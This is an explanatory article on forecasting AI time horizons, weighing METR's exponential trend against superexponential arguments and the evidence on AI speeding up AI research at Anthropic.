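Reasoning here means the training, introduced with o1 in 2024, that teaches a system to work through a problem before answering. The factor in brackets is 1 without reasoning, rises as reasoning improves, and then levels off, so reasoning produces a one-off acceleration. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so only later measurements can test it. The continued growth reported in November counts against the forecast, unless there has been another breakthrough, which can be added to the model but not predicted by it.

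### Why some forecasters expect a superexponential horizon

The original timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included a superexponential trend in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. One argument for such a trend is that a system able to do any task a person can, however long, would by definition have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to grow superexponentially at some point to get there.

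Kwa calls this a good argument. It does not require AI research to speed up, because the horizon measures AI ability in human time. A ten-year project may need few skills beyond those needed for a one-year project. If so, a steady rise in ability could extend a system's horizon from one year to ten very quickly.

Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian estimated how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes a human, without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted results on withheld groups of tasks better than METR's approach did.

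This finding does not undermine METR's exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. Their estimates of underlying ability, suitably rescaled, almost coincide with METR's published horizons. The finding matters more for extrapolation, because the suite contains no task longer than 30 hours. Beyond that length, horizons could rise sharply without any acceleration in ability if difficulty flattens again, or stall while ability keeps improving if difficulty steepens.

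The argument about infinite horizons also doesn't establish when the acceleration should begin or how fast it should be. Kwa notes that the AI Futures Project's forecast is highly sensitive to the parameter for how successive doublings speed up or slow down. Changing it can move the predicted date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and he says there is little data on the parameter.

More data would help distinguish exponential growth from faster growth only if METR could measure long horizons accurately. Suppose one trend doubles every four months, while another starts at the same rate but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The faster trend is only 1.3 times as high after one year, well within METR's error bars, and 6.5 times as high after two. But starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes, both trends pass the task suite's 16-hour limit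 within the first year, before anyone could tell them apart.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's chart and of *AI 2027* greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He points out that the length of the real research tasks that AI systems inside OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

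The growth implied by these percentages also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. A logistic curve through the two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are very rough because each curve has just two points and must be extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in either group. Still, Naam's slow growth and a fairly fast exponential can both correctly describe the same work, and neither is evidence that growth is superexponential.

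### One-off causes and research feedback

The acceleration around 2024 may have a one-off cause. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown tenfold a year since. It attributes the faster pace to companies spending a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That share cannot keep multiplying once it is large, so the post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

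The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, also fits a one-off acceleration. The index combines many benchmarks, and Epoch AI dates a break in it to April 2024, after which it rose at a steady rate. This makes chance a less likely explanation for the bend in METR's data, although the two measures are not independent because they cover many of the same AI systems.

For an acceleration to continue, its cause must persist. The leading candidate is the use of AI in AI research, where better systems help researchers build still better ones. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores on its own version of Epoch's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that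 faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers that figure very uncertain.

This is the most direct evidence for a lasting cause, because METR examined the research process as well as the trend. But outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow during its comparison period.

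A ratio between two periods cannot show whether the rate is still rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public systems alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased systems rule this out, and adding the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. These systems make a faster rate more likely, but a few months of higher scores could still come from one jump to a new steady rate.

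The strength of the feedback is harder to establish than its existence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the newest internal system made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, and individual productivity is not the same as the speed of a company's research. Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, the rate of progress has less than doubled, so something other than employees' working time must also limit research.

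METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks to progress over the next 12 months, but its views on bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.
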